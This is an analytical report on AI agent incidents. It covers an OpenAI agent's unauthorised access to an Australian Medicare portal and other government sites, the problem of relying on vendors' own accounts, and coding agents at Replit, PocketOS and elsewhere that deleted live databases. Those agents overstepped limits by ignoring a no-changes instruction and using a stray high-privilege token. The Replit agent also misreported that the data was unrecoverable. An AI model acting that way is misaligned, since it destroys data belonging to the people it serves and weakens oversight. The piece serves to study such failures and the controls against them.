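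Services Australia's rule that people make the final decisions offered no protection here, because it covers only the agency's own use of AI. The UAE's control tower would have the same limit, since it can log agents that federal bodies connect to it, but an outsider's agent would look like ordinary website traffic. Voluntary registration, as in Estonia's plan, would also miss an agent whose developer did not know it was visiting the site.

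### Relying on the vendor's account

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government had to begin its investigation with the account given by OpenAI, whose agent had broken in.

Some of that account has independent support. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and the government pointed out that the portal was separate from the main Medicare system and held no such personal data. Services Australia could check both facts about the portal without OpenAI's help, and it was also able to confirm the portal's weakness.

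It is harder to establish which files the agent opened and whether it did anything else on the server. OpenAI's transcripts might show this, but even an honest company has an interest in how others interpret its records. To check the transcripts, the agency would need to have kept its own server logs since June. The government started a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. It has published the recommendations of its wider review but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The public therefore cannot tell how much of OpenAI's account investigators confirmed from other records.

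In September the government mentioned the Medicare portal and three other sites where the agent's activity appeared normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company knew of no further cases in Australia but would adjust its approach if it found more.

OpenAI struggled partly because it had so many records to review. It was using roughly 7,000 specialised processors to review about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than US$500,000 a day. It had notified over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. A record of the Medicare access existed for weeks before anyone at the company noticed it. The same could happen to a government that logs everything its agents do but cannot afford to review the logs.

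Anthropic told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government sites. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is again a company's report on its own agents. McMullen concludes that governments need to hold their own records. Her proposed log, signed at each step, would work for agents that a government admits to its systems, but for an uninvited agent the useful record would be the one kept by the system it entered.

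Vendor monitoring can still shorten the delay. OpenAI began monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

The Australian government wants to make such notices compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that reporting a breach by their agents is currently voluntary, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require reports and create a regulator able to impose penalties. It is also considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing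 harm.

A reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had had to report within three days of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard in mid-August instead of September, still about 57 days after the intrusion. The review also recommended better treatment for companies that report promptly. This makes sense when a government depends on companies to look for their own agents' misconduct, because heavy penalties alone could discourage them from looking.

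It is unclear whether the intrusion was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but it also says police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australian law already prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It is harder to establish whether anyone at OpenAI had the intention or knowledge that an offence requires, and no court has considered that question.

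### Agents that deleted data they were able to change

In other incidents, the agent destroyed data belonging to the people or companies it was working for. The best-known cases involve software developers and small companies, and none involves a government register.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a live database that held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without permission. That restriction existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still write directly to the database.

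The agent reported what it had done and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The confession seemed frank, but he could have lost the database if he had believed all of it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and offered a refund. The company then began separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent building an application would not work on its users' real data.

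The PocketOS incident in April 2026 was more damaging. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses and was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to fix a problem with login details in a test environment, but it deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting provider, Railway (HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*).

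Nobody had chosen to give the agent the power to delete the database for this task. According to The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, which draws on the founder's account and other press reports, the agent searched the company's code and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token had standing permission to do far more than the repair required. Railway also stored the backups in the same place as the live data, so the deletion erased both.

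Afterwards, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against guessing. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, said the rules matched Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules, and complained that both safeguards had failed at once. Both safeguards were text that the agent had to interpret and follow, and neither could make Railway refuse the request.

One of the rules the agent quoted in its confession prohibited irreversible commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of source code, unless the user asked for them. The agent had used a different kind of command, which deleted storage through Railway. The confession was good evidence that the agent could recite its instructions, but the token's permissions and Railway's storage arrangements explained much more about which control had failed.

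According to early reports, PocketOS lost about three months of customer data. It spent more than 30 hours recovering with an older backup, and staff rebuilt recent records by hand from payment e-mails and calendars. A land registry in the same position would have to find every sale and mortgage registered since its last good backup. Meanwhile, some owners could have sold their property to buyers who relied on the old entries.

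Crane blamed Cursor, the Claude model and his hosting provider, Railway, while many people online thought the incident was entirely his own fault (Baba Aissa, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, 2026). Both views have some merit. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, but Railway had designed the backup system and Cursor had advertised a tool that was supposed to follow its rules. Whatever PocketOS might recover from its suppliers, its staff first had to spend time on the repair. Its customers also lost records, although they had chosen neither the agent nor the host.

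A third case shows that a newer model did not remove the danger. In July 2026 the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported that an agent using Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent told the developer that the database was gone and that it was to blame. This was more useful than a false claim of success because the developer could start recovering the data at once. However, the backups restored only part of it. SecurityLab highlighted the agent's unrestricted rights.

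None of these agents needed to bypass a security control. In two cases, separate credentials for live and test data might have made the command fail, even if the agent misunderstood its task. PocketOS was also using an agent for a test environment, but the token in its code worked on live data.

### How often this happens

Like the court cases, these incidents became known because something went badly wrong, so they do not show how often agents delete data or how many changes they make safely. HotHardware mentions several other losses, including 2.5 years of a developer's records and a dissertation, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of changes agents made.

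The published cases also leave out mistakes that nobody notices. A company knows within minutes that it has lost its whole database, but a pensioner whose payment is €12 too low may never find out, and the office may have no reason to check. The Medicare intrusion could also have gone unnoticed, since the agency learned of it only from OpenAI. News reports therefore probably overstate the share of failures that are spectacular.

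The deletions also do not show that a government agent would behave in the same way. Coding agents often have broad control over a system so that they can build and repair it, whereas a benefits agent may have only a form with five fields. The benefits agent could not delete the database through that form, but it could enter the wrong income thousands of times.

Governments are better placed than journalists to measure how often agents make mistakes. If every UAE federal agent connects to the control tower, officials could count how many licences agents renewed in a year and how many of those renewals someone later reversed. They would also need to check a random sample of renewals against the original documents, because counting reversals would miss mistakes that nobody noticed.
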